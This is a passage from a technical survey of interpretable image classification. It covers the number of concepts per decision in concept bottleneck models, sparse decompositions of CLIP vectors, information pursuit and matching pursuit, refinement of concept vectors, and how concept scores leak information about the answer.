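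Another approach is to split the decision into a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) argues that each branching point needs a number of random concepts proportional to d to keep the classes separable. A tree with ten branching points would then need about ten times as many random concepts as a single layer.

### Counting the concepts in a decision

The more common remedy is to limit how many concepts each class can use. Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the number of nonzero weights in the final layer divided by the number of classes. In the badger example it is 3. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, so that a person can check every concept behind a decision.

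A small NEC severely limits how well random concepts can work. In 512 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.04. A set of 600 random directions together captures all of w's squared length, but the five that best match w capture only about 8% of it. A direction that represents a useful concept can match w much better.

To test this, Srivastava and colleagues compared random concepts with LF-CBM and their own model, VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to identify which concepts are visible in the training images. All results below are at an NEC of 5.

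| Images and network | Random concepts | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that an NEC of 5 controls information leakage, meaning that the scores carry little useful information beyond the named concepts. The last row is a clear exception, because random concepts beat LF-CBM by 15 points. Neural collapse may explain this. That ResNet-18 had already learned to classify these bird species, so its representations of each species may lie close together, and projections onto a few directions, chosen almost arbitrarily, could be enough to tell many species apart. Random concepts also do much better on ImageNet with the ResNet-50, which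 was trained on ImageNet, than with CLIP. The networks differ in other ways too, but it is safest to report a random baseline for each network instead of relying on a fixed NEC.

If a dense layer is trained without the limit and users see only the five most important concepts, the smaller contributions they don't see often determine the decision. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on the birds by deleting all but the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of LF-CBM's decisions and 81% of those made by the method from *Language in a Bottle*, but only 0.12% of those made by VLG-CBM, which was trained at an NEC of 5.

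### Weights or contributions?

NEC also limits the total number of concepts. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15, which may be too few if the members of a class look very different. ImageNet's pineapples, for example, include both peeled ones and ones growing in a field. De Santis and colleagues instead count contributing concepts (NCC). For each image and class, they multiply each score by its weight, ignore the signs, and count how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total. For "badger" above, the contributions are 3, 2 and 0.5, and the first two make up only 91%, so the count is 3. A class can have many nonzero weights and still have a low NCC, as long as only a few concepts contribute much for any one image.

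A low count doesn't guarantee meaningful concepts either. De Santis and colleagues replaced VLG-CBM's concepts for the birds with random words, and at an NCC of only about 1.5, its accuracy still came close to the original network's. This happens because VLG-CBM looks for a concept only in images of the classes to which a language model has assigned it. If "curved beak" is assigned to one species, all its positive examples come from that species, so learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the species, and the word itself hardly matters. When De Santis and colleagues looked for every concept in every image, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random words.

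*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a decision depends on a few concepts by intervening on them. It ranks concepts by how much hiding each one changes the score of the correct class, then removes them one by one, or starts with none and adds them back. If the decision depends on a few concepts, performance falls quickly as concepts are removed and recovers quickly as they are added. This tests what the model relies on, but a model whose concepts are class labels under other names would do very well.

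### Results with about five concepts

De Santis and colleagues built a model, M-CBM, whose concepts come from the network it is meant to explain. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the network's representations and used GPT-4.1 to name each feature from example images. They then used GPT-4.1 to label about 1,000 images for each concept, and trained the concept layer on these labels. They compared M-CBM with LF-CBM, the corrected VLG-CBM, and the method from *Discover-then-Name* (2024), which uses SAE features of CLIP directly and names each one with the closest word. The table shows accuracy at an NCC of 5.

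| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, corrected | 69.1% | 64.6% | too expensive |
| LF-CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| *Discover-then-Name*, CLIP transformer | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

M-CBM is 3 to 7 points less accurate than the original network. On the bird dataset, it beat its random-word baseline at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two were similar from about 10 onwards. Its accuracy therefore provides some evidence that the concepts matter when it uses five, but none when it uses ten or more.

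Accuracy on the birds is a questionable target in any case. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and Shaker, 2026) reports that classifiers trained on the concept annotations of individual bird photographs identify the species correctly only about 37% of the time. CBMs usually train on labels that are the same for every bird of a species, and these agree with the individual annotations only about 82% of the time. A model that uses these human-labelled concepts and scores far above 37% must get some of its accuracy from something other than what annotators saw in each photograph.

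*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the whole concept vocabulary instead of the number of concepts per class. It starts with a large set of SAE features and an ordinary classifier as a teacher. Each round adds the feature that best explains the remaining difference from the teacher's output, much as orthogonal matching pursuit adds directions to a code. It searches only features active in parts of the input that the teacher uses and the current concepts miss. On six image and two text datasets, accuracy stayed close to the teacher's with about a tenth as many concepts as earlier methods that need no concept labels. With a few dozen concepts, a person can check every name, which isn't practical with thousands.

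### Making the scores sparse

Concept scores can also contain zeros. CLIP scores every image on every concept, and related words all score highly, so a picture of a poodle matches "dog", "puppy" and "pet" at once. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) avoids some of this by using a curved space in which general concepts enclose specific ones. A concept's score is exactly zero unless the image lies inside its region. With no limit on the number of concepts, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 69.5% to 72.2% for the same underlying network.

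SpLiCE instead decomposes the image vector into words. For each image, Bhalla and colleagues solve the sparse coding problem described earlier, with its penalty on total strength, but they use a fixed dictionary of CLIP's vectors for words and short phrases. Once "poodle" has explained part of the image vector, "dog" and "puppy" have less left to explain, and the penalty pushes their strengths towards zero. This seems to help prediction too. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) reports much higher accuracy for concept scores from a sparse decomposition than for CLIP's similarity scores.

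The dictionary contains the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in image captions from the web, after removing near-duplicates and phrases that mean little more than their two words combined. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative strengths because few concepts have a natural opposite. "Tiger" has none, for example, though "night" might serve as the opposite of "day". Even antonyms are not opposites in CLIP's space. Allowing negative strengths slightly improved the reconstruction but made the chosen words match human captions less well.

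SpLiCE has to correct for the gap between CLIP's images and texts. Suppose the vector for an image of stripes is (1, 0, 1) and the vector for the word "striped" is (1, 0, −1), because all images share the component (0, 0, 1) and all texts share (0, 0, −1). Their dot product is zero, so the word seems unrelated to the image. After we subtract each group's average, both vectors become (1, 0, 0). SpLiCE subtracts the average of a large set of photographs from the image vector and the average of the dictionary from each word vector, then rescales the results to length one. To reconstruct the original image vector, it adds the image average back.

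SpLiCE's reconstructions are often no closer to CLIP's vectors than reconstructions from a dictionary of random directions. But the word dictionary does much better than the random one on classification, so SpLiCE passes a test that dense CBMs fail. In one experiment on celebrity portraits, replacing CLIP's vectors with the reconstructions lowered accuracy from 98% to 97% for gender and from 91% to 88% for glasses. Removing the words for glasses from the codes lowered accuracy further, to 69% for glasses but only to 96% for gender.

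The loss is greater on ImageNet, because many of its classes are animals that one or two common words can't describe. SpLiCE still describes some of them well, for instance breaking down "curly-coated retriever" into "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Adding class names such as "red-breasted merganser" to the dictionary raised accuracy significantly, but a class's own name does little to explain why a bird belongs to that class.

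Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, apply a similar decomposition to CLIP's weights, so they need no images. They split the weights of each attention head into separate directions and describe each direction with a few words. One direction's description includes "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". Their method favours words that resemble those already chosen. This makes the descriptions easier to read, but it could make a direction look more coherent than it is.

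### A dictionary from the statistics of the data

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, argue that a fixed list of words will always lose information if CLIP's concepts differ from the words on the list. They instead learn concept directions from the data and name them afterwards. They first test whether the data have preferred directions by rotating each image's vector at random, which destroys any such directions, and comparing the result with the original. The vectors for ImageNet photographs differed clearly from their rotated versions, while those for images of pure noise did not (p = 0.62 and 0.81 on two measures).

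The method starts like principal component analysis, which finds a subspace but not the concepts within it. Zhao and colleagues then use Varimax, an older statistical method that rotates the axes until each image has a few large strengths and many small ones. Suppose one image has only "striped", at strength 3, and another has only "furry", also at strength 3. The fourth powers of the strengths add up to 81 + 81 = 162. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, all four strengths have size 2.12, and the sum falls to 81. Varimax chooses the axes with the larger sum, which here are the original ones.

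Zhao and colleagues prove that this method recovers the correct axes, apart from order and sign, if the concept strengths are independent and extreme values are more common than in a bell curve. They report that it has lower reconstruction error than other methods. On a dataset where the background gives misleading clues, removing background concepts raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 22.6%.

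The method reconstructs better, but its directions must be perpendicular, so there can't be more of them than dimensions, and it can't represent superposition. It also assumes independence, which is a strong assumption because beaches and swimwear often appear together. Varimax makes most strengths small but not exactly zero, so a predictor built on them would need a further limit before a person could read its decisions in full. Without one, it would have the same problem as the dense layers whose decisions changed when only five weights remained.

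### Concept cones

Rocchi and colleagues use concept cones to compare the concepts of CBMs with those that SAEs find. The cone of a dictionary is the set of all sums of its directions, each multiplied by a non-negative strength. In two dimensions, the cone of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is the wedge between them. It contains (3, 1), which is 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1), but not (0, 1), which would require a negative strength. If an SAE has found the concepts that people care about, each of the CBM's directions should be a combination of a few of the SAE's.

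Coverage measures how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) captures the concepts of a concept bottleneck model (CBM). It is the share of the CBM directions' squared length that non-negative combinations of the SAE's directions can reproduce. Random dictionaries also score well on it. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, coverage was 0.17 for a trained SAE and 0.87 for an untrained one, probably because random directions are spread widely while learned ones concentrate where the data are. The trained SAE did better on other measures. For example, a weighted sum of its features explained 71% of the variation in the CBM's concept scores, compared with 32% for the untrained one.

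Individual features matched much less closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between each SAE feature and its closest CBM concept was 0.21 in this case, and at most 0.35 for the other networks. Allowing more features to be active made the CBM's scores easier to predict but the directions less similar.

The comparison may cause some of this mismatch. A CBM's weights are probes, whereas the SAE dictionary used here contains concept directions. Since a concept's probe and direction can be almost perpendicular, the two methods could agree on a concept and still score badly. The prediction test avoids this because it compares strengths, but it can combine many SAE features to predict each concept. A decision that uses five named concepts could therefore involve far more than five SAE features.

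## How can a predictor reach a decision with the fewest questions?

A concept bottleneck model scores every image on the same list of concepts. Some interpretable classifiers instead treat each concept as a question about the input, such as "Is it striped?", and use the answers so far to choose the next question, as people do in twenty questions. The prediction depends only on these questions and answers, so they form a complete explanation of it.

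*Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) defines the best strategy as the one that needs the fewest questions on average while keeping the label probabilities close to those that the full input would give. The user supplies a set of questions that is sufficient for the task, meaning that two inputs with the same answers to every question also have the same label probabilities. Finding the best strategy is NP-complete, and no known efficient method works in general. The paper therefore uses information pursuit, a greedy method that Geman and Jedynak introduced in 1996 to track roads in satellite images. At each step, the method chooses the question whose answer should reduce the uncertainty about the label the most.

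### Measuring what an answer is worth

The entropy of a label Y measures how uncertain it is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Eight equally likely animals have an entropy of 3 bits, and two have an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between an answer Q and the label is the average drop in entropy from learning the answer:

I(Q; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Q)

Suppose the animal is equally likely to be a zebra, a horse, a tiger, a lion, a penguin, an ostrich, a great white shark or a salmon. The table shows how many bits of information each question gives at the start and after the answer to "Does it have fur?"

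| Question | At the start | After "fur: yes" | After "fur: no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it have fur? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is it striped? | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| Does it have hooves? | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| Does it have feathers? | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| Is it heavier than a person? | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| Is it a zebra? | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0 |

The animal determines every answer here, so the best question is the one that splits the remaining animals most evenly. Information pursuit starts with the question about fur. If the answer is yes, it moves on to stripes and hooves, and otherwise to feathers and weight. Three questions identify any of the animals, and no strategy can do better, because a yes-or-no answer gives at most 1 bit of information. A fixed list drawn from the first five questions would need all five to identify every animal.

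*Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (Chan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) argues that this rule removes the need to clean up a list of concepts beforehand. Once an answer has established that a bird is small, "Is it tiny?" adds almost no information. A question about red cars has the same answer for every bird, so it provides zero bits. With 200 equally likely species, "Is it a blue jay?" provides only 0.05 bits. But class names are this uninformative only in the early questions. When two species remain, naming one of them provides a full bit, as much as any question about the bird's feathers, so class names can still end up in an explanation.

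### When is the greedy choice good enough?

A predictor that looks only one step ahead can miss questions that are informative only in combination. Suppose the label depends on whether the answers to two independent yes/no questions agree, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Either answer alone gives no information about the label, but the two together determine it. As a partial safeguard, the method in *Interpretable by Design* stops only after the best remaining question has offered almost no information for several steps in a row.

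If every possible yes-or-no question is available, the greedy method needs on average at most one more question than the best strategy. In practice, only some questions are available, and Loveland showed in 1985 that the greedy method can then do very badly. In some artificial cases with 1,600 labels, it needs at least 100 times as many questions as the best strategy.

Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, explain why this rarely happens in practice. Suppose that at every step the chosen question has a probability of "yes" within δ of one half. If the label determines all the answers, the greedy method needs on average at most

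H(Y) / h(½ + δ)

questions, where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability p of "yes". Each question then yields at least h(½ + δ) bits, and H(Y) bits are enough to identify the label. Even for δ = 0.4, where a question might split the candidates 90 to 10, the bound is only about twice H(Y).

The test used two collections of labelled attributes, with every label equally likely. No strategy can use fewer questions on average than the entropy of the label distribution.

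| Labels | Questions available | Entropy | Questions used, greedy | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 animals | 85 | 5.64 | 5.73 | 6.17 |
| 200 bird species | 312 | 7.64 | 7.70 | 8.93 |

Choosing questions greedily is nearly optimal here, but these answers are unusually clean. For the birds, Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced each photograph's annotations with the majority answer for its species, so all photographs of a species had the same answers. Annotations of individual photographs are a much poorer guide to the species, as the previous section noted.

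If 10% of answers are wrong at random, each answer provides at most 0.53 bits, so collecting 7.64 bits takes at least 14 questions on average instead of 8. Errors that depend on each other are harder to handle. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) reports that greedily reducing uncertainty often performs poorly in that case, and proposes a different score that accounts for the dependencies. A model such as CLIP probably makes such errors, because whatever leads it to misjudge "furry" in a picture could also lead it to misjudge "fluffy".

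### Training a network to ask

Calculating mutual information for the animals only requires counting, but for photographs it requires the probability of every answer given the label and all earlier answers. In 2022 Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimated these probabilities with a generative model, which learns how answers and labels occur together, and drew new samples from it after each answer. The method was slow, and its explanations were not always short. It needed about 199 questions on average to identify the topic of a HuffPost news item.

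Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, write that using the generative version to classify handwritten digits from patches of 3 × 3 pixels would take weeks. Their variational version trains two networks instead. The querier takes the questions and answers so far and chooses the next question, and the classifier predicts the label from all the answers. Each training step works as follows:

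1. Take an image and a set of questions, along with their answers.
2. Let the querier choose one more question and add its answer.
3. Let the classifier predict the label, and adjust both networks to reduce the cross-entropy loss.

Minimizing the average cross-entropy teaches the querier to follow information pursuit. With the best possible classifier, this loss equals the label's remaining entropy after the new answer, which is its entropy before the question minus the question's mutual information with the label. The querier can't change the entropy before the question, so it can lower the loss only by choosing a more informative question.

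The proof assumes perfect networks, which is demanding because there are up to 10¹⁴⁹ possible histories when each of 312 questions can be unasked, answered "yes" or answered "no". Training therefore starts with random sets of questions and later switches to sequences that the querier produces. The trained networks were 10 to 100 times faster than the generative version and about as accurate.

Someone still has to write the questions and answer them for every training image. Chan and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3 to list visual attributes of each class, which gave them between 300 and 45,000 questions per task. They used CLIP's similarity scores as the answers. But a language model may leave out questions the task needs.

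Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit*, learn the questions as well. Each question is an adjustable point in CLIP's space, and the method always replaces it with the nearest vector for an actual phrase, so every question can be read. Training alternates between several updates of the two networks with the questions fixed and one update of the questions with the networks fixed. Updating everything together would disrupt the querier, which identifies questions only by number. If question 17 changed from "wings" to "fur", what the querier had learned about when to ask it would be wrong. Sparse coding alternates its updates in a similar way. On several image benchmarks, the learned questions gave better results than questions written by people or language models.

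### From questions to matching pursuit

Information pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit both choose one concept at a time and account for earlier choices. In *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI*, Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal prove that the two algorithms are almost the same when the questions are suitably defined.

The proof uses a list u of d independent random numbers, each from a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The quantity to predict is f(x)·u, and the answer to question i is aᵢ·u, where aᵢ is a concept direction. Both are weighted sums of the same random numbers, so they are jointly Gaussian. Their correlation ρ is the cosine of the angle between f(x) and aᵢ.

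For Gaussian quantities, mutual information has a simple formula. The entropy of a bell curve with variance v is ½ ln(2πe·v). Learning the answer reduces the target's variance from v to v(1 − ρ²), so its entropy falls by

I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For the representation (3, 4), with "striped" at (1, 0) and "furry" at (0, 1), the cosines are 0.6 for "striped" and 0.8 for "furry", so the questions provide 0.22 and 0.51 nats. The information grows with the size of the correlation, so the best first question is about the concept with the largest absolute cosine.

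Once we know the answer for "furry", the part of f(x) along that direction no longer adds uncertainty. The remaining residual, (3, 0), lies along "striped", so a second answer determines the target. In general, the remaining variance equals the squared length of the residual. The next question is about the concept whose own unexplained part has the largest absolute cosine with the residual.

Ordinary orthogonal matching pursuit uses the dot product with the residual and doesn't divide by the length of the concept's unexplained part. This can change which concept it picks. Take the representation (4, 1, 0) and three directions, a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a₃ = (0, 0.8, 0.6). Both methods pick a₁ first, which leaves the residual (0, 1, 0).

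| Direction | Dot product with the residual | Unexplained part | Cosine with the residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₂ | 0.6 | (0, 0.6, 0) | 1 |
| a₃ | 0.8 | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |

Ordinary matching pursuit picks a₃ and then needs a third direction, while the information rule finishes after picking a₂ because it chooses the direction that lowers the remaining error most. Signal-processing researchers already knew this rule as orthogonal least squares.

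With random dictionaries, the two methods recovered the correct code almost equally often. Soussen and colleagues had earlier proved that, for any given set of concepts, either both methods recover every combination of strengths in as many steps as there are concepts, or neither does. The information rule reportedly does better when directions are strongly correlated, which could matter for CLIP, whose word vectors lie close together.

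### Information about the image or about the label?

The Gaussian assumption is true by construction rather than a claim about real answers, because Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal introduced the random numbers in u themselves. But this makes the target a random projection of the image's representation instead of the label. Their rule therefore finds the concepts that best describe the picture, which may not be the ones that distinguish its class from others. For a bird on a branch, "branch" could be an excellent question by this measure but almost useless for naming the species.

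The CLIP-IP-OMP classifier uses the rule to write each image's CLIP vector as a weighted sum of concept vectors, then applies a linear classifier to the weights. It resembles SpLiCE but allows negative weights. For a picture of a tiger, the chosen concepts included "black and white striped fur" with a positive weight and "salty flavor" with a negative one.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the scene dataset Places365, CLIP-IP-OMP was about as accurate as LF-CBM and used far fewer concepts. When explanations were short, it was also more accurate than variational information pursuit on every dataset.

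Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute this early advantage to CLIP-IP-OMP having access to the image before it chooses any concept, while information pursuit has only the earlier answers. This makes the lengths hard to compare, because CLIP-IP-OMP's choice of concept is itself informative, whereas in twenty questions all the information comes from the answers. Choosing one of the roughly 4,500 concepts available for ImageNet can convey up to 12 bits, far more than one yes-or-no answer. Naming one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes at most 10 bits.

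The rule needs no training, so most of the computing time goes to computing the codes. Decomposing the 1.28 million ImageNet training images into 50 concepts each took about 40 hours on one graphics card, compared with about 50 hours to train LF-CBM once and four days for variational information pursuit.

### What slightly wrong concept vectors cost

All these calculations take the concept vectors as given. CLIP learned its vectors from noisy web captions, so its vector for "striped" may not point exactly in the direction that represents stripes in images. Liang, Michielssen and Fattahi (2025), in *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement*, calculate how much damage this misalignment can do in the Gaussian model.

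They assume that the true concept directions are perpendicular and have length one, and that the representation is a sum of k of them, each with a strength of at least γ in size. They then allow every concept vector to be wrong by a distance of up to ε. For small enough ε, some set of wrong vectors raises the expected squared error by at least

81(k − 1)ε²γ² / 200

With ten concepts of strength 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 81 × 9 × 0.01 / 200, or about 0.036. The target's total variance is the squared length of the representation, 10, so the guaranteed damage is less than 0.4% of it.

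This bound proves that the worst-case error is above zero, but it's too small to show that inaccurate vectors are a serious problem. The actual worst-case error could be larger. If the predictor weights each answer by the dot product of its concept vector with the representation, as Liang and colleagues' simplified predictor does, each weight can be off by at most 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32. If the predictor still picks the right ten concepts, the added error is at most 10 × 0.1 = 1, or 10% of the variance.

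An error of 0.1 is also small, equivalent to an angle of about 6 degrees. When all strengths are equal, the theorem covers errors of up to about 14 degrees. The gap between CLIP's images and texts is probably much larger than that, so experiments are needed to show whether correcting the vectors helps in practice.

### Letting the concept vectors move

Liang and colleagues' remedy, constrained concept refinement, adjusts the concept vectors during training but keeps each one within a distance ρ of where it started. For image classification, it works as follows:

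1. Take the CLIP vectors of all the concepts and spread them apart so that they are closer to perpendicular.
2. Compute the dot product of each concept vector with the image vector, and set it to zero if its size is below a threshold.
3. Predict the class from the remaining values with a linear layer.
4. Adjust the linear layer and the concept vectors to reduce the classification loss, then move any vector that has gone too far back to the limit.

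The method selects all the concepts in one step, much as a sparse autoencoder does, instead of asking questions in sequence. This makes it faster than CLIP-IP-OMP, which took 33 hours to process ImageNet, compared with about 2 hours for this method on the same hardware with a similar number of concepts. Unlike CLIP-IP-OMP, it also uses the labels to shape the concepts.

Liang and colleagues prove that in the Gaussian model, refinement moves the vectors towards the true directions while the error falls to zero. For 1,000 concepts with ten active at a time and strengths of 1, this guarantee requires on the order of 10¹³ examples, ignoring constants. The vectors must also start within 0.04 of the true ones, which is less than half the distance they were allowed to move in the experiments.

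The refined model was more accurate than CLIP-IP-OMP, LF-CBM and the same model without refinement on four of the five image benchmarks. The exception was CUB-200, which covers 200 bird species. Liang and colleagues explain that LF-CBM had an advantage there because it used a ResNet-18 trained on those birds, while the refined model relied on CLIP. The table shows how many concepts the refined model used and how far refinement moved their vectors, with ρ set to 0.1.

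| Images | Concepts per image | Share of all concepts | Average movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 8.7% | 0.056 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 2.4% | 0.061 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 28 | 13.2% | 0.062 |
| Places365 | 44 | 2.0% | 0.041 |
| ImageNet | 49 | 1.1% | 0.097 |

The comparison with the unrefined model is the most useful because only the refinement differs. But the gains come with long explanations. On ImageNet and Places365, the refined model used more than 40 concepts per image, while people can comfortably follow only about 32. With only ten concepts, CLIP-IP-OMP's accuracy on ImageNet fell to about 63%. Liang and colleagues don't report the refined model's accuracy with so few.

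The average movement on ImageNet was also nearly the maximum allowed, so most vectors must have stopped at or near the limit. Without that limit, training would probably have moved them further, so choosing ρ means choosing how much meaning to risk for accuracy. Liang and colleagues checked the meanings by looking at example images, and the selected concepts seemed relevant.

### Asking from general to specific

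The animal game went from broad questions to narrow ones because broad questions split the animals evenly. Matching pursuit doesn't follow this order, and it can choose both "animal" and "vehicle" for a picture of a cat. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) prevents this by searching along a tree of concepts.

Their dictionary contains the differences between each concept and its parent. A cat is then the sum

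animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal) = cat

Without the differences, the sparsest explanation of a cat would be the single concept "cat". The search starts at the top of the tree and can only add a child of the last concept it chose. Since an early mistake would make every later choice wrong, the method keeps several partial paths and drops those with the largest residuals.

This works best if related concepts lie close together, separate branches stay apart, and the difference between each child concept and its parent is perpendicular to the parent. Nguyen and colleagues found that CLIP's representations of ImageNet mostly fit this pattern. However, their test for right angles is weaker than it looks. They compute each parent as the average of its children, so the differences between the children and the parent add up to zero, and the dot products of these differences with the parent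 average zero whatever the data.

On ImageNet, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-100, the method chose the concepts on the correct path more reliably than orthogonal matching pursuit and a concept bottleneck model. Its classification accuracy was similar to theirs when there were plenty of training images. With only a few images per ImageNet class, it was more accurate than the other interpretable methods, probably because the tree rules out many false matches.

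The score for choosing correct concepts favours this method, because it can only return valid paths, while the other two can return any combination. Each path ends at the class itself, so the last step of the explanation partly repeats the prediction. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that "polar bear" minus "bear" could represent white fur, but they compute these vectors from average images of each class, and polar bears tend to appear on snow, so the difference may also reflect the background.

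## Do the concepts mean what their names say?

A direction named "white fur" may partly measure snow, and a classifier that uses it can still be accurate. Anyone who interprets a decision through named concepts therefore needs evidence beyond accuracy that each score measures only the named property, not other information that helps the prediction.

### Matching factors to human concepts

One approach is to first recover the variables that generated the data and then name them. Causal representation learning looks for such variables, for example the position, rotation and hue of an object in a picture. Under suitable assumptions, its methods provably recover each variable, but in an unknown order and on an unknown scale. One of the learned variables may be hue, but we don't know which. Uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries leave order and scale similarly undetermined.

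*Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) gives a method for matching factors to concepts from a small number of labelled examples. For each concept, the method predicts the label from all the factors at once, with a penalty that pushes each factor's weights to zero as a group. The factor with the largest weights is the best candidate. If two concepts share a best candidate, the method chooses the one-to-one matching with the largest total weight.

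Their guarantee assumes that each concept depends on exactly one factor, through a weighted sum of p functions chosen in advance. It also assumes that label noise follows a bell curve and that the factors are nearly uncorrelated. For m concepts, the method then finds all the weights to within an error E, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of labelled examples n satisfies

n ≥ 64c²σ² · (p + √(8p log(m/δ)) + 8 log(m/δ)) / E²

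Here σ is the size of the label noise, and c is larger when the factors are more correlated. The matching is correct if E is at most half the length of the true weights. With ten concepts, one function per factor, noise a tenth the size of the signal and correlations of up to 0.036, the bound requires about 2,500 labelled examples for 95% confidence. For a thousand concepts, it requires about 4,500, because the number of concepts enters the bound only through a logarithm.

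The assumption about correlation is strict and never allows a correlation above 1/14, or about 0.07. Fokkema and colleagues motivate their work with a network that learns "cow" from photographs taken in Switzerland and associates cows with mountains. Data of this kind would violate the limit. In simulations, the method still worked at much higher correlations.

The table shows results for the simplest version of the method, with factors from several learning algorithms.

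| Data and source of the factors | Wrong matches, 10 examples | Wrong matches, 100 examples | Variation explained, 10,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated time series, DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 77% |
| Simulated time series, iVAE | 56% | 20% | 28% |
| Rendered 3D objects, CITRIS-VAE | 49% | 3% | 44% |
| Rendered 3D objects, iVAE | 45% | 0% | 48% |

With 10,000 examples every match was correct, but in the second row the matched factors explained only 28% of the variation in their concepts, so a correctly named factor can still measure its concept badly.

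All of this requires that the first step separated the underlying variables and that the concepts people care about are among them. That is plausible for the hue of a rendered object but less so for "curved beak" in a photograph. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran et al., 2024) weakens this requirement. It assumes only that the concepts of interest are linear in the underlying variables, and proves that sufficiently diverse data then identify those concepts, even if the other variables remain unknown.

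### How a score can carry the answer

Most concept bottleneck models (CBMs) have no such guarantee. They learn from concept labels, and often learn the concepts and the final answer together, by minimising

λ · (concept loss) + (answer loss)

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates information leakage, where a concept's score carries information about more than that concept, in an example with only two yes-or-no concepts. The correct answer is "yes" if at least one of them is present. With λ = 1, the score for concept 1 also varied with concept 2 and with the answer. With λ = 0.01, the score's distribution looked more like the answer's than concept 1's.

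Suppose, as an invented example, that the final layer outputs "yes" whenever the score for concept 1 is above 0.2.

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Correct answer | Score for concept 1 | Model's answer | Answer after correcting the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | No | 0 | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.4 | Yes | **No** |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

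With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the score detects concept 1 perfectly, and all the answers are right. But the model does not use concept 2. In the second row, replacing 0.4 with the true value of 0 turns a right answer into a wrong one.

Trained networks do this too. On pictures of simple 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues compared a network with λ = 0.1 to one with λ = 0.01. Both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the answer. When every concept score was replaced with its true value, the λ = 0.1 network matched a final layer trained on the true concepts, while the λ = 0.01 network was 67 percentage points worse. Raising λ reduced leakage but never removed it, and above about 10 the networks began to learn the answer poorly. Leakage was also greater when scores could take a wider range of values than the yes-or-no labels.

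### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how much a score and the true concept reveal about the answer. With ĉᵢ as the score, cᵢ as the true concept and y as the answer, the concepts-task leakage is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

If the four cases in the example are equally likely, the answer has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The true concept 1 provides 0.31 bits about it, but the score provides all 0.81, so the leakage is 0.62. A second measure, interconcept leakage, makes the same kind of comparison between pairs of concepts. If the score for concept 2 is perfect, the interconcept leakage here is 0.41.

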